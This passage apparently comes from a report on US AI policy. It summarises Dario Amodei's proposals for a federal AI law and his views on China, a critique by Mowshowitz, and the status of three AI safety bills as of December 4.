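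In November Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He also opposed letting federal law override most stricter state rules. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

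*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei answers the race argument by saying the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supported three bills to tighten chip controls for this purpose. Mowshowitz agrees with him on China but considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate."

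None of the three AI safety bills had become law by December 4. A bill that passes Congress will need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.
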